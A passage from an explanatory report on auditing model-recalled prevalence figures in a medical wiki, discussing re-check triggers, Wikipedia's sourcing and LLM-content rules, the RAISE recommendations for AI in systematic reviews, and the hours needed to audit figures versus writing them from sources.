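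A figure should be checked again as soon as a new round of the survey is published, the case definition changes, the source is corrected or retracted, or a reader objects. A fixed limit, such as three years between checks, catches changes that these triggers miss. Cureus took 16 months to retract the article that cited the bixonimania preprint, so a wiki that added the article during that time and never checked it again would have missed the retraction. Someone also has to act on the triggers. Grokipedia collected more than 13,000 suggestions from readers while no person or model was deciding on them.

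### What existing rules require

Wikipedia's guideline on medical sources would exclude this wiki's figures on two grounds. Biomedical information needs reliable, published secondary sources, ideally review articles, and it "must accurately reflect current knowledge". The preference for reviews differs a little from the ranking in the previous section, which puts registries and national surveys first. It protects readers from editors who pick one striking study, but a review can repeat an old count for years, so a checker should still trace a review's figure to the study it came from.

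Since March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has prohibited using them to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use a model to translate articles under separate rules, or to polish their own writing, as long as the model adds no content of its own, such as a recalled prevalence. The previous version banned only new articles written from scratch, so a model could still have added figures to existing pages (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). German-language Wikipedia has a similar ban but allows editors to use AI for research and for finding errors (heise, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

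A ban on model-written text is hard to enforce because some people write like chatbots, and under the English guideline, editors should not punish anyone on style alone. The sourcing rule is easier to apply to numbers, because an editor can remove an unsourced prevalence figure without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

Organisations that produce systematic reviews allow the use of AI but regulate it. In November 2025, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence endorsed the RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis) recommendations. Their *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025) makes authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. Cochrane also expects authors to report their use of AI openly and ensure that it does not compromise the rigour of their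 methods. Flemyng (2025) advises them to follow the latest version of RAISE because the recommendations will keep changing.

These rules are for systematic reviews, but they also suit the wiki's model judge. If the auditor publishes the judge's sensitivity and specificity, along with the number of human checks used to estimate them, readers can assess whether the judge was good enough. A recalled figure would fail under either approach, because Wikipedia would reject it for having no source and a review author who had to answer for it would have no source to cite. However, neither approach sets a maximum error rate, so the publisher has to choose one, preferably before seeing the audit's results.

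### Auditing compared with writing from sources

If the wiki's publisher had set a limit of 3%, a measured error rate of 15% would clearly exceed it. Correcting the errors in the sample would not help much, because about 1,600 figures remain unchecked and 200 to 240 of them are probably wrong. The publisher could check all the remaining figures, remove them, or start again from sources.

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to find and assess a source for a figure. An auditor then needs 5 minutes to interpret the vague sentence and compare it with the source, plus another 5 to correct the figure if it is wrong. A writer who starts from the source needs only 3 more minutes to record the number and its context.

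| Plan | Hours of work | Figures without a checked source |
|---|---|---|
| Check 200 high-stakes and 200 sampled figures | 175 | 1,600 |
| Check all 2,000 figures | 875 | 0 |
| Write all 2,000 figures from sources | 767 | 0 |

The sampled audit takes little work only because it leaves most of the errors in place. A full audit takes more work than writing from sources, and the result is the same: a number with a source. The recalled figure adds almost nothing, since the auditor should search without relying on it.

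Better search tools strengthen this argument. If a model with search cut the 20 minutes to 5, a full audit would take about 375 hours, and writing from sources would take about 267 hours. Any tool that can find the reference value for an audit could also have found it when the page was written.

Figures copied from sources need checking too. People writing medical papers misquote their references about 17% of the time, and *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, spot-checked the editors' citations to make sure they were real. Copied figures are much quicker to check than recalled ones, because the checker only has to open the source and find the number. If each check takes 4 minutes, a sample of 200 takes about 13 hours, compared with 83 hours for 200 recalled figures.

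Auditing makes sense when people are already using the wiki. The publisher can check the high-stakes figures immediately, hide the other numbers until someone has found a source for each, and start with the most-read pages.
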